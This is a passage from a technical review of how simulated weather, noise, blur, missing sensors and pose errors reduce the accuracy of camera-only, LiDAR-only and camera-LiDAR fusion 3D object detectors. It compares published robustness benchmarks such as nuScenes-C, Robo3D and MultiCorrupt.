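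The network can also make a wrong prediction with high confidence. *RayD3D* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a wrong distance moves an object only along the ray from the camera through its true position. Suppose the network recognises a car and gets its size and heading right, but places it at 23 metres instead of 20. The 3-metre error exceeds the nuScenes limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres and falls within only the 4-metre limit. At each of the three stricter limits, the benchmark counts both a miss and a false alarm.

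If a detector made this mistake with every object, and no other mistake, its AP would be 1 at the loosest limit and 0 at the others, for an mAP of 0.25. Its NDS would be only 0.125, because none of its boxes would be within 2 metres of a true object, so their correct sizes and headings would not count towards the score.

One important cue to distance in a single image is apparent size, which is inversely proportional to distance. A car that is 40 pixels tall at 20 metres is about 35 pixels tall at 23 metres, so a corruption that obscures its outline by a few pixels can cause a 3-metre error in the estimated distance.

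One result from Dong and colleagues fits this account. When they changed the scale of objects in the data, the camera-only detector BEVFormer retained 42% of its mAP, and three other camera-only detectors retained between 28% and 35%. BEVFusion, which also has LiDAR distances, retained 94%. Some of the loss may come from the change of size itself, but a network that judges distance by size would also place an enlarged car too close.

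Depth errors lower scores even more on KITTI, because its overlap rule rejects a predicted box for a 4-metre car if the box is 80 centimetres out of place. The three camera-only detectors that Dong and colleagues ran on KITTI score only 7 to 11 AP on cars in clean images. When the objects are rescaled, all three score below 0.4 AP.

### Camera-only detectors on nuScenes-C

Camera-only detectors are more accurate on nuScenes before corruption, so their losses are easier to compare. Dong and colleagues tested four of them. FCOS3D and PGD process each image separately and then merge the boxes, while DETR3D and BEVFormer combine the six views inside the network. The table shows mAP averaged over five severity levels, with retained accuracy in brackets.

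| Corruption | FCOS3D | PGD | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 23.19 | 34.71 | 41.65 |
| Snow | 2.01 (0.08) | 2.30 (0.10) | 5.08 (0.15) | 5.73 (0.14) |
| Impulse noise | 3.55 (0.15) | 3.78 (0.16) | 14.32 (0.41) | 13.99 (0.34) |
| Gaussian noise | 3.96 (0.17) | 4.33 (0.19) | 14.86 (0.43) | 15.04 (0.36) |
| Motion blur | 10.19 (0.43) | 9.64 (0.42) | 11.06 (0.32) | 19.79 (0.48) |
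| Uniform noise | 8.12 (0.34) | 8.48 (0.37) | 21.49 (0.62) | 23.00 (0.55) |
| Rain | 13.00 (0.54) | 13.51 (0.58) | 20.39 (0.59) | 24.97 (0.60) |
| Fog | 13.53 (0.57) | 12.83 (0.55) | 27.89 (0.80) | 32.76 (0.79) |
| Strong sunlight | 17.20 (0.72) | 22.77 (0.98) | 34.66 (1.00) | 41.68 (1.00) |

Across all corruptions, including several that alter individual objects, the two one-image detectors lose 57% and 54% of their mAP, and the two multi-view detectors lose 46% and 45%. Dong and colleagues explain that a one-image detector predicts 3D boxes without considering the structure of the scene, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

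The multi-view detectors' advantage over the one-image detectors comes mainly from noise and fog. In rain, all four retain between 54% and 60% of their accuracy. Under motion blur, DETR3D retains less than either one-image detector, and in snow none of the four is usable. The multi-view detectors are also newer and more accurate on clean data, so the number of views is not the only difference between the two types. BEVFormer, which also uses earlier frames, retains more than DETR3D under motion blur but slightly less under noise.

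The mild result for fog may understate the effect of real fog, because the ImageNet-C fog in these images does not depend on how far away objects are. Real fog hides distant objects first, and those are already the hardest for a camera to locate.

### RoboBEV and the part that depth plays

RoboBEV's corrupted version of nuScenes is also called nuScenes-C, but it is a separate dataset. Xie and colleagues report retained NDS, which falls more slowly than retained mAP when a detector misses objects. They also tested SurroundDepth, a network that only estimates depth, and measured its average error as a fraction of the true distance.

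| Corruption | Depth error, SurroundDepth | Retained NDS, BEVDet | Retained NDS, DETR3D | Retained NDS, camera-only BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.320 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Fewer colours | 0.334 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Brightness | 0.339 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Darkness | 0.354 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Snow | 0.423 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
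| Dead cameras | 0.485 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Lost frames | 0.497 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Unlike DETR3D, BEVDet and BEVFusion predict depth explicitly. The last column is for a camera-only version of BEVFusion, which keeps only about a quarter of its NDS in the dark and a third in snow.

The scores in the two rows for missing images understate the damage. Xie and colleagues switch off two, four or five of the six cameras, which leaves 39% of the images on average, yet all three detectors retain about two thirds of their NDS. NDS also measures how accurately a detector describes the objects it finds, and the detector can still describe objects in the remaining views.

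Among the corruptions that don't remove any images, snow and darkness cause the largest depth errors and also reduce the accuracy of BEVDet and BEVFusion the most. Xie and colleagues found the same link inside a detector when they compared the depth maps BEVDepth predicted from clean and corrupted images. Snow and darkness changed the maps most and reduced accuracy most. However, depth errors cannot be the only cause of the lost accuracy. Motion blur and brightness raise SurroundDepth's error by practically the same amount, but BEVDet retains 55% of its NDS under motion blur and 68% under brightness. Blur presumably also makes objects harder to recognise.

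*RayD3D* measures position error directly. In one example, corruption raises a camera-only detector's average position error from 0.72 to 1.00 metres and lowers its NDS from 37.20 to 6.06. Ding and colleagues treat this as a loss of depth accuracy, but the measure also includes sideways errors. In addition, the nuScenes rules assign an error of 1 to any class in which a detector finds less than a tenth of the objects, so a value of exactly 1.00 may mean that the detector found almost nothing, rather than that it found objects and misplaced them.

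Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors without explicit depth prediction are more robust. In snow, the detectors that predict depth retain 14% to 31% of their NDS, while the others retain 36% to 59%. But most of the detectors that predict depth also received smaller images, typically 704 by 256 pixels compared with up to 1600 by 900 for the others, and most were not pretrained on a related detection task.

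*RayD3D* reduces these differences by testing each model with the same backbone, a ResNet-50, and images of more similar size. On average, BEVDepth4D, which predicts depth, retains 61.1% of its NDS, and BEVFormer, which does not, retains 62.1%. BEVFormer still retains more in snow (34% against 22%), but BEVDepth4D retains more in the dark (42% against 28%). Explicit depth prediction is thus more a weakness in snow than a general one. BEVFormer can also misplace objects, because its attention layers may assign one pixel to several places on the ground.

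Image corruption can also greatly reduce the accuracy of a detector that doesn't predict depth. Fast-BEV gives every distance along a camera ray the same weight, and later layers locate the object. Under severe Gaussian noise, its mAP falls from 0.277 to 0.017, according to *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (Chung, An and colleagues, 2026). Because Fast-BEV has no depth estimate, the noise must reduce accuracy by corrupting the image features.

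Detectors that score higher on clean images generally also score higher on corrupted ones, but some lose their whole lead. Sparse4D has an NDS of 0.544 on clean images, compared with 0.422 for DETR3D. On corrupted images, Sparse4D retains 55% of its clean score and DETR3D retains 71%, so both end up at 0.30.

Using earlier frames can make a camera model more robust to corruption. SOLOFusion, which merges image features over time, retains 61% of its NDS with a short history and 64% with a long one. In BEVFormer, errors from successive corrupted frames accumulate, but its features remain closer to the clean ones than they do without history.

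### Texture, outlines and frequency

Motion blur barely changes how many bright and dark pixels an image contains, yet it greatly reduces accuracy. Fog and added brightness change this distribution much more but reduce accuracy the least. Xie and colleagues therefore conclude that a shift in this distribution does not predict the damage, which depends more on how the pixels are arranged.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading of the sky, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that noise is concentrated in the high frequencies, and fog and loss of contrast in the low ones. Image classifiers trained on noisy images coped better with noise and many kinds of blur but worse with fog and low contrast, because they had learned to ignore fine detail and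 depend on coarse structure. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out that blur also affects the high frequencies, but by removing them.

A related theory from the same period held that convolutional networks such as ResNet recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. On this view, noise and blur do so much harm because they destroy texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory by removing one kind of information at a time. Texture was removed by smoothing surfaces with a filter that largely preserves edges, and local shape by cutting each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

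| Viewer | Retained accuracy without texture | Retained accuracy without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Humans | 0.98 | 0.76 |

All of them, including the 20 human participants, depend much more on local shape than on texture. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. Shuffling also creates artificial block edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, and these may account for part of the drop.

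Blur probably does harm mostly by weakening outlines, since the networks get by with little texture. Gaussian blur left 31% of the high-frequency energy and 58% of the gradient structure, a measure of outlines, while the edge-preserving filter left 49% and 86%. The same reasoning applies to noise, which leaves the outlines in place but surrounds them with false ones.

Other recent tests suggest that corruptions should not each be linked to a fixed frequency band. Xie and colleagues call snow high-frequency noise, while *FastDINOv2* (2025) groups it with blur in the middle band. *FastDINOv2* also reports that changing the order of coarse and detailed images in training changes which corruptions DINOv2, a widely used backbone, withstands. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), fog lowers accuracy by up to 70% on tasks where texture identifies the class, but it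 is one of the mildest corruptions for BEVFormer and DETR3D. The damage depends on both the information a corruption removes and the information the network has learned to use.

Newer backbones tolerate some corruptions well. *Align & Invert* (2025) reports that, in a test on 100 images, DINOv2 features stayed close to the clean ones under blur and reduced resolution. This robustness does not automatically carry over to driving. When Xie and colleagues gave BEVDet a CLIP backbone and trained the whole detector as usual, its average retained NDS rose only from 58.5% to 59.1%. Unlike a classifier, which needs to name one large object, a detector must find many small ones and judge their distance.

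### Snow and darkness

Snow covers parts of objects, adds bright false edges and reduces contrast. In the *RayD3D* experiments, BEVDet retains 16% of its NDS in snow after training on clean images, but 81% after training on images with the simulated corruptions. Most of the necessary information must still be in the snowy image, so the covering is probably not the main cause of the loss. The network trained on clean images had not learned to use that information. When cameras are dead and the information is gone, the same training raises the figure only from 66% to 69%.

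Darkness lies in between, at 29% and 55%. It reduces every contrast in the image. At 30% of the original brightness, a brightness difference of 0.2 becomes 0.06, which sensor noise can hide. The loss also depends on the backbone. In the dark, BEVDet retains 29% of its NDS with a ResNet-50 and 12% with a Swin Transformer, the type of backbone that BEVFusion uses.

Detection accuracy also falls on real night images, not only on simulated ones. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D on the daytime part of nuScenes, and its mAP fell from 0.305 by day to 0.016 at night. A version trained in dry weather lost less in real rain, falling from 0.297 to 0.215. Night scenes also differ from day scenes in their traffic and locations, so darkness may not account for the entire drop at night.

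### Why lens distortion costs little

Lens distortion moves pixels without adding false edges or removing much detail. In tests by Gao and colleagues, seven fusion systems kept an average of 96% of their accuracy under distortion, compared with about 80% under either kind of blur. They suggest this may be because the distortion visibly changed only the borders of the images.

Their results for different tasks support this explanation. The three detectors and two trackers retain between 0.96 and 0.99, while the two depth-completion systems, whose output extends to the edges of the image, retain 0.94 and 0.92. An object near the middle of the image keeps its outline, apparent size and position, so the camera branch can still recognise it and place it at the right distance. But all seven systems had an undamaged point cloud, and a camera-only detector might lose more. A stronger distortion that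 reached the middle of the image would also shift pixels away from their matching LiDAR points, much as a calibration error does.

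## What a corrupted point cloud does inside the LiDAR branch

A LiDAR sensor measures the distance to every point, so the LiDAR branch does not have to estimate it. The branch infers an object's shape from which cells of space contain points and which are empty. Corruption can move points into the wrong cells, remove points from cells that should contain them, or add points to cells that should be empty.

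### From points to boxes

The branch first assigns each point to a voxel. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a benchmark of networks that use only LiDAR, write this step as

v = floor(p / l)

where p is one coordinate of the point, l is the width of the voxel and "floor" means rounding down. If the voxels are 7.5 centimetres wide, a point at 20.03 metres gives 267.07 and lands in voxel 267, which begins at 20.025 metres. An error of 1 centimetre towards the sensor puts the same point into voxel 266.

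The branch then turns the points in each voxel into one set of numbers. The simplest way is to average their positions and intensities. PointPillars uses pillars, which are voxels that span the full height of the scene, and keeps the largest value of each learned feature among the points in a pillar.

In a typical voxel detector, filters called sparse convolutions combine neighbouring voxels over wider and wider areas. They skip empty voxels, which saves a lot of computation, but the detector then has no record of whether a voxel is empty because a pulse crossed clear air or because its echo faded in fog.

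The bird's-eye view and the detection head that follow work much as they do in BEVFusion, though CenterPoint adds a second stage that refines the boxes. Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD do not use voxels and instead compute features directly from a subset of the points.

### Three LiDAR-only detectors on nuScenes-C

Dong and colleagues tested three detectors that have no camera branch. The table shows mAP averaged over five severity levels, with retained accuracy in brackets.

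| Corruption | PointPillars | SSN | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.69 | 46.65 | 59.28 |
| Randomly thinned points | 27.27 (0.98) | 46.14 (0.99) | 58.60 (0.99) |
| Crosstalk | 25.92 (0.94) | 44.08 (0.94) | 56.64 (0.96) |
| Uniform noise | 25.60 (0.92) | 45.00 (0.96) | 56.12 (0.95) |
| Rain | 27.71 (1.00) | 46.50 (1.00) | 56.08 (0.95) |
| Snow | 27.57 (1.00) | 46.38 (0.99) | 55.90 (0.94) |
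| Gaussian noise | 19.41 (0.70) | 39.16 (0.84) | 45.79 (0.77) |
| Moving object | 19.38 (0.70) | 35.11 (0.75) | 44.30 (0.75) |
| Fog | 24.49 (0.88) | 41.64 (0.89) | 43.78 (0.74) |
| Lost field of view | 8.87 (0.32) | 15.40 (0.33) | 20.84 (0.35) |
| Motion-compensation error | 3.85 (0.14) | 10.39 (0.22) | 11.02 (0.19) |

CenterPoint has the highest score in every row, but its lead over SSN shrinks from 12.6 points on clean data to 2.1 points in fog and 0.6 points when motion compensation fails.

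Corrupting the point cloud lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80%. The size of the loss depends less on how many points are affected than on whether the errors of neighbouring points are independent and whether any points remain on the object. Random thinning, for example, affects the whole cloud but lowers accuracy by only about 1%.

### How much noise a voxel absorbs

Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres disturbs each point independently. If a voxel contains five points, some errors are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel in the mean. The standard deviation of the mean is

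σ / √n = 5 cm / √5 ≈ 2.2 cm

which is tiny compared with a car. This calculation assumes, however, that the same five points stay together. With 7.5-centimetre voxels, a point that starts at a random place in its voxel has only about a 51% chance of staying between the same two walls along one axis. For both horizontal axes together the chance is about 26%, so roughly three quarters of the points end up in a different column of voxels. With 1 centimetre of noise, about 80% stay.

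A smooth car door therefore becomes a ragged layer several voxels thick, and some of these voxels contain only one point, so averaging within them cannot reduce the error. The later filters still help because they combine neighbouring voxels, including those that points have strayed into. Distant objects benefit least. A pedestrian who returns only a handful of points has mostly one point per voxel, and even averaging over the entire body leaves a larger error than for a nearby car with hundreds of points.

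If this account is right, losses should be small at first and grow faster as noise increases. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in tests of eight LiDAR detectors on corrupted KITTI data. Gaussian noise on the points of objects lowered AP for cars by 1.5 points at the mildest of five levels, 9.1 at the middle level and 29.7 at the most severe.

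Li and colleagues also sorted the predicted boxes by type of error. With noise over the whole scene, the share of boxes that had the right class but overlapped a real object too little to count as correct rose from 9.8% to 14.5%. The share with the wrong class rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. So under noise the detectors mostly still find the car and classify it correctly, but they put the box in the wrong place or make it the wrong size. KITTI requires a high overlap, so many of these inaccurate boxes count as misses.

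For a detector, the detail that small voxels preserve seems to matter more than the extra averaging that larger voxels provide. When Kong and colleagues varied voxel size in CenterPoint, smaller voxels improved its results under every corruption they tested. Larger voxels did help against jitter in a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each point instead of drawing boxes. Comparisons between detectors give mixed evidence on whether wider cells absorb more noise. In Dong and colleagues' KITTI results, PointPillars, whose pillars are usually 16 centimetres wide on that dataset, retains 95% of its AP under Gaussian noise, compared with 80% for SECOND, which usually has 5-centimetre voxels. But on nuScenes, PointPillars retains less than CenterPoint, even though its cells are again wider.

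### Missing beams, blind sectors and false points

Averaging cannot restore a surface that returns no points. The nuScenes LiDAR spreads 32 beams over 40 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 45 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. At that distance, three or four beams hit a car 1.5 metres high. If only every eighth beam remains, the gaps grow to 3.6 metres, and all the beams may miss the car.

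Deleting points at random thins the point cloud without leaving large gaps. Li and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.7 AP points when they deleted random points from the whole scene, 3.2 when they deleted entire layers, and 15.5 when they cut pieces out of the objects themselves.

In *Robo3D*, removing between 8 and 24 of the 32 beams leaves nuScenes detectors with 69% to 78% of their NDS. A harsher corruption, "cross-sensor", imitates a cheaper LiDAR by removing beams and then half of the points on the remaining ones, which leaves detectors with 46% to 58% of their NDS. A fusion detector can be just as sensitive. In tests by Hao and colleagues, BEVFusion retains 86% of its NDS when jitter disturbs both sensors but only 30% when the LiDAR loses beams and the cameras stay clean.

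A LiDAR whose field of view shrinks from 360 to 120 degrees provides no data on two thirds of the surroundings, so a LiDAR-only detector cannot reliably detect objects there. The three detectors on nuScenes-C differ greatly in clean accuracy, yet they retain similar fractions of it under this corruption: 32%, 33% and 35%. This suggests that the loss comes almost entirely from the missing coverage rather than the network design. Better features for the remaining points would not recover the objects in the blind sector.

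In fog, the missing echoes leave fewer points on distant objects, which had few to begin with. The false echoes near the sensor fill voxels that should be empty, and a dense cluster of them can resemble an obstacle. Li and colleagues isolated the second effect by scattering random points through the scene. The share of predicted boxes that overlapped no real object rose from 46% to 53%, but AP fell by only about 3 points. Most of the extra false boxes probably had low confidence scores and so ranked below the correct ones.

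The loss in fog depends heavily on the simulation settings. Li and colleagues report a drop of 0.05 AP points in their thinnest fog and 4.9 in their thickest. In *Robo3D*, KITTI detectors lose between a fifth and a third of their AP, even though both benchmarks use Hahner and colleagues' fog simulator. The small losses that Li and colleagues report are therefore not evidence that LiDAR detectors stay accurate in dense fog.

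### When the car misjudges its own movement

Motion compensation corrects a point cloud for the car's movement during each LiDAR rotation. It uses the car's pose (its recorded position and heading) at the time of each measurement to place all points where they would lie if the sensor had recorded them from one place. On nuScenes, detectors usually also use poses to merge about ten successive rotations into one denser cloud covering half a second of driving.

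In the LiDAR-only tests by Dong and colleagues, small simulated pose errors reduced CenterPoint's mAP from 59.28 to 11.02, the largest loss from any corruption.

Small pose errors do so much damage because many points share them. An error of 10 centimetres in the car's position moves every affected point by 10 centimetres in the same direction, and the mean of five such points, or of five thousand, is wrong by the full 10 centimetres. An error in the heading grows with distance:

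shift ≈ distance × angle in radians

An error of 1 degree (0.0175 radians) moves a point 50 metres away by 87 centimetres.

A uniform shift of this size cannot by itself explain a loss of four fifths, because a box 87 centimetres out of place still passes three of the four distance limits on nuScenes. Either the simulated errors were larger, or they also distorted the cloud. Distortion is likely if each of the merged rotations gets its own pose error. The side of a parked van then appears several times at slightly different places and angles, and the network has to detect an object in a shape that was not in its training data.

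The "moving object" corruption is a second example of a shared error, because it shifts all the points of a single fast object together. None of the six LiDAR-only detectors tested on KITTI-C compensates for this kind of error. They all retain between 63% and 66% of their AP, whether or not they use voxels. Their results vary far more under Gaussian noise, where they retain between 74% and 95%.

Motion compensation has a smaller body of evidence than noise or weather. Dong and colleagues had to leave it out of KITTI-C, since KITTI does not supply the pose of each frame, and the ranking on nuScenes depends on how large they made the pose errors. (A wrong calibration between LiDAR and camera is a different fault, which leaves the point cloud intact.)

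### PV-RCNN and 3DSSD on KITTI-C

On clean KITTI data, PV-RCNN and 3DSSD differ by only about 4 AP points. PV-RCNN combines voxel features with features of individual points, while 3DSSD is a fast point-based detector. The table gives Dong and colleagues' AP for cars at moderate difficulty.

| Corruption | PV-RCNN | 3DSSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.39 | 80.03 |
| Randomly thinned points | 82.79 (0.98) | 77.65 (0.97) |
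| Cutout | 76.09 (0.90) | 73.05 (0.91) |
| Gaussian noise | 65.11 (0.77) | 59.14 (0.74) |
| Crosstalk | 82.34 (0.98) | 46.49 (0.58) |
| Fog | 79.47 (0.94) | 45.89 (0.57) |
| Snow | 52.35 (0.62) | 27.12 (0.34) |
| Strong sunlight | 79.91 (0.95) | 26.09 (0.33) |

The detectors lose similar shares of their accuracy when points are missing or slightly displaced. But 3DSSD loses a much larger share than the others under crosstalk, fog, snow and sunlight, all of which scatter points into empty space.

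The way 3DSSD selects points probably explains this. To save time, it keeps only a small sample of the cloud, favouring points that differ most in position or features from those already chosen. This normally preserves small, isolated objects. But a stray point in mid-air is also isolated, so it is likely to enter the sample and take the place of a point on a car. PointRCNN, the other purely point-based detector in the test, loses less but still retains only 78% in sunlight and 89% under crosstalk.

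3DSSD loses 24% of its AP on average across all corruptions, PointPillars 16% and PV-RCNN 14%. The designers of PointPillars and 3DSSD aimed for speed, and Dong and colleagues suggest a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They found no clear general advantage for voxel-based detectors over point-based ones.

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their KITTI tests, in which voxel detectors did better under most corruptions. The average losses were close, though. PointRCNN lost 11.6 AP points and the six voxel detectors lost 10.1 to 12.2, so the least robust detector was a voxel detector.

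### Robo3D across three datasets

In *Robo3D*, Kong and colleagues applied the same eight types of LiDAR corruption to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. The table shows the range of accuracy that detectors retained on each dataset. The paper's "motion blur" is called jitter here because it adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate.

| Corruption | KITTI, 7 detectors | nuScenes, 5 detectors | Waymo, 5 detectors |
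|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 1.00–1.02 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Crosstalk | 0.90–0.99 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Incomplete echo | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Missing beams | 0.73–0.81 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.81–0.88 |
| Jitter | 0.70–0.75 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Fog | 0.69–0.80 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Snow | 0.54–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Cross-sensor | 0.56–0.78 | 0.46–0.58 | 0.63–0.73 |

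Wet ground is almost harmless because it removes points from the road but not from cars and people. Cross-sensor is the most damaging corruption on nuScenes, where the LiDAR has only 32 beams to start with, compared with 64 for KITTI and Waymo.

The jitter results are the most surprising, because the nuScenes detectors retain the most accuracy even though their points moved by far the farthest, with a standard deviation of 20 to 40 centimetres against 4 to 10 on KITTI and 6 to 13 on Waymo. Kong and colleagues conjecture that training on sparse data makes a network more resilient to local noise but more fragile when points go missing throughout the cloud. The datasets also measure accuracy differently. A box that is 30 centimetres out of place passes every distance limit on nuScenes, but it can fail KITTI's overlap test if its size or heading is also slightly wrong. This alone could explain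 much of the difference in retained accuracy.

They extend the conjecture to snow, but their own scores do not support it there. The Waymo detectors, which use a dense sensor, retain 88% to 99% of their accuracy in snow, more than any of the nuScenes detectors.

*Robo3D*'s snow scores also disagree with those from nuScenes-C, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Both benchmarks apply the same snowfall simulator to nuScenes, but nuScenes-C uses rates of up to 7.3 millimetres per hour and *Robo3D* at most 2.5. Despite the heavier snow, the three detectors tested on nuScenes-C retain 94% to 100% of their mAP, while those in *Robo3D* retain only 66% to 71% of their NDS, which is normally the more forgiving measure. The difference must therefore come from how the two groups implemented the simulation or set up the detectors.

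The results for rain on KITTI are similarly doubtful. In tests by Li and colleagues, rain lowers AP by about 26 points at every severity level. They suspect that the simulator causes a fixed loss because many KITTI points have a recorded intensity of zero. If so, most of this loss is an artefact of the simulation.

### Do noisy training data make LiDAR detectors tolerant?

On nuScenes-C, the LiDAR-only detectors lose less than 20% of their mAP on average. Dong and colleagues attribute this to training on real point clouds, which always contain ranging errors and gaps where one part of an object hides another, so the network learns to cope with both. This is a hypothesis, because they did not train the same detector on cleaner and noisier point clouds and compare its tolerance.

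The pattern of losses is compatible with an effect of training. Detectors handle thinned points and mild noise well, both of which occur in every recording, but they handle blind sectors and wrong poses badly, which are rare in a carefully prepared dataset. But the same pattern would appear without any effect of training, because independent errors average out, while shared errors and missing surfaces do not.

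Li and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that grouping neighbouring points into voxels reduces the effect of both random displacement and missing individual points. Voxels cannot be the whole explanation either. On KITTI-C, PointRCNN, which does not use voxels, still retains 76% of its AP under Gaussian noise, between the voxel detectors Part-A² (74%) and SECOND (80%). The voxel detectors that Li and colleagues tested also vary widely, losing between 4.7 and 17.1 AP points under noise on objects.

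In an experiment that comes closer to testing the role of training, they retrained the detectors with a method that randomly alters parts of the objects in the training data. The average loss under noise on objects fell from 12.4 to 11.5 AP points, but under noise on the whole scene it barely changed (9.65 against 9.59). So more varied training data do not automatically make detectors much more tolerant of noise. The hypothesis could still hold, because the original data already contained real sensor noise, and the detectors may have learned most of what they could from it.

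A decisive test would vary the noise in the training data and keep everything else the same. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) takes this approach, pretraining a network under different noise distributions and evaluating each version on different corruptions. However, this comparison measures reconstruction loss, which does not necessarily change with detection accuracy.

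## How the fusion step spreads or contains the damage

Each branch passes its damaged output on to the fusion step. If one sensor still works, a good fusion step uses it to make up for the other. Yu and colleagues propose that when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than one that uses only the working sensor. Many designs fall short of this standard, and how they fail depends on where they combine the image and the point cloud.

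### Missed boxes in late and cascaded fusion

In a cascade, the image detector sets a ceiling for the whole system:

recall = (share of cars with a 2D box) × (share of those cars that the 3D stage finds)

If blur makes the image detector miss three cars in ten, the system finds at most seven in ten, however good the point cloud is.

Late fusion has no such ceiling, because CLOCs keeps LiDAR boxes that overlap no 2D box and only changes their scores. It learned how to score them from clean images, where a LiDAR box without a matching 2D box is often a false alarm. When blur hides a car from the 2D detector, the car's correct LiDAR box is likely to get a low score and rank below false alarms.

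Gao and colleagues ran one detector of each type on KITTI. The table shows retained AP for cars, averaged over three severity levels except in the two rows for complete loss.

| Corruption | CLOCs (late) | Frustum ConvNet (cascaded) | EPNet (deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, camera | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Defocus blur, camera | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
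| Impulse noise, camera | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian noise, LiDAR | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Impulse noise, LiDAR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Rain, both sensors | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fog, both sensors | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| No camera signal | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| No LiDAR signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet lose almost the same share of accuracy under each type of blur and image noise. Both use Cascade R-CNN as their 2D detector, so most of the loss probably comes from cars that this detector missed. EPNet has no separate image detector, and its LiDAR points stay in the network even when the image features attached to them are bad. Dong and colleagues built their corruptions independently and got nearly the same results for EPNet, which retained 0.90 of its accuracy under motion blur and 0.97 to 0.98 under Gaussian and impulse image noise.

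Late fusion can discard all the good LiDAR detections when the camera signal is missing. SECOND, the LiDAR branch of CLOCs, reaches 81.59 AP on its own in Dong and colleagues' tests. Yet CLOCs scores zero with an intact point cloud and no image, even though its LiDAR branch still detects the cars. When Gao and colleagues added a shortcut that carries confident LiDAR boxes past the fusion step, the retained accuracy rose by 0.94.

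Under LiDAR noise, the order reverses and EPNet loses the most accuracy. The cause may be its LiDAR branch rather than deep fusion itself, since Dong and colleagues found that Focals Conv, another deep-fusion detector, retains 0.96 of its accuracy under Gaussian LiDAR noise. Gao and colleagues tested only one detector per fusion type, so their results show how damage spreads through particular systems but don't establish a ranking of the three types.

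### How deep-fusion designs let damage in

After BEVFusion has stacked the camera and LiDAR features of each square, its filters compute weighted sums of the form

fused = w_C · c + w_L · l + b

where c and l are the camera and LiDAR features, w_C and w_L are learned weights, and b is a constant. If corruption changes the camera features by δ, the sum changes by w_C · δ, whether or not the LiDAR features are correct. The weights stay the same after training, so this step cannot reduce the camera's influence in the dark or increase it for a distant car with few points.

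A single fusion setting for the whole scene would not be enough, because the more reliable sensor can differ between objects in the same frame, depending on distance, visibility and point density. *SARFusion* (2026), a detector based on this observation, chooses camera, LiDAR or fused features separately for each object query. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that detectors with a shared BEV map lose substantial accuracy when data from either sensor are missing or noisy, and replaces BEVFusion's fusion step with a module for such cases.

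TransFusion generates its object queries from the point cloud alone, so a car that returns no points gets no box, even if it is clearly visible in the image. A corrupted image does less harm because it can only impair the refinement of existing queries.

DeepInteraction treats both sensors as equally important and exchanges features between the camera and LiDAR branches early and in both directions, so noise from one sensor can enter the other's features before either branch has finished processing its own data.

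SparseFusion and CMT keep camera and LiDAR data more separate. SparseFusion detects objects in parallel camera and LiDAR branches. The branches exchange only a little information before a light attention step combines their results. CMT turns image and LiDAR features into separate tokens, which are lists of numbers tagged with a position in space, and its object queries collect information from both kinds. CMT was also trained with one sensor missing at random.

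### MultiCorrupt's results by model

These descriptions largely follow Beemelmanns and colleagues, who use them to explain their own MultiCorrupt benchmark results. The table shows retained NDS, averaged over three severity levels. It includes IS-Fusion, which they added to the benchmark in July 2024.

| Corruption | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | IS-Fusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
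| Fewer beams (LiDAR) | 0.786 | 0.689 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Fewer points (LiDAR) | 0.925 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.882 |
| Brightness (camera) | 0.937 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Darkness (camera) | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.929 |
| Missing cameras | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| Fog (both) | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.583 |
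| Snow (both) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Motion blur (both) | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
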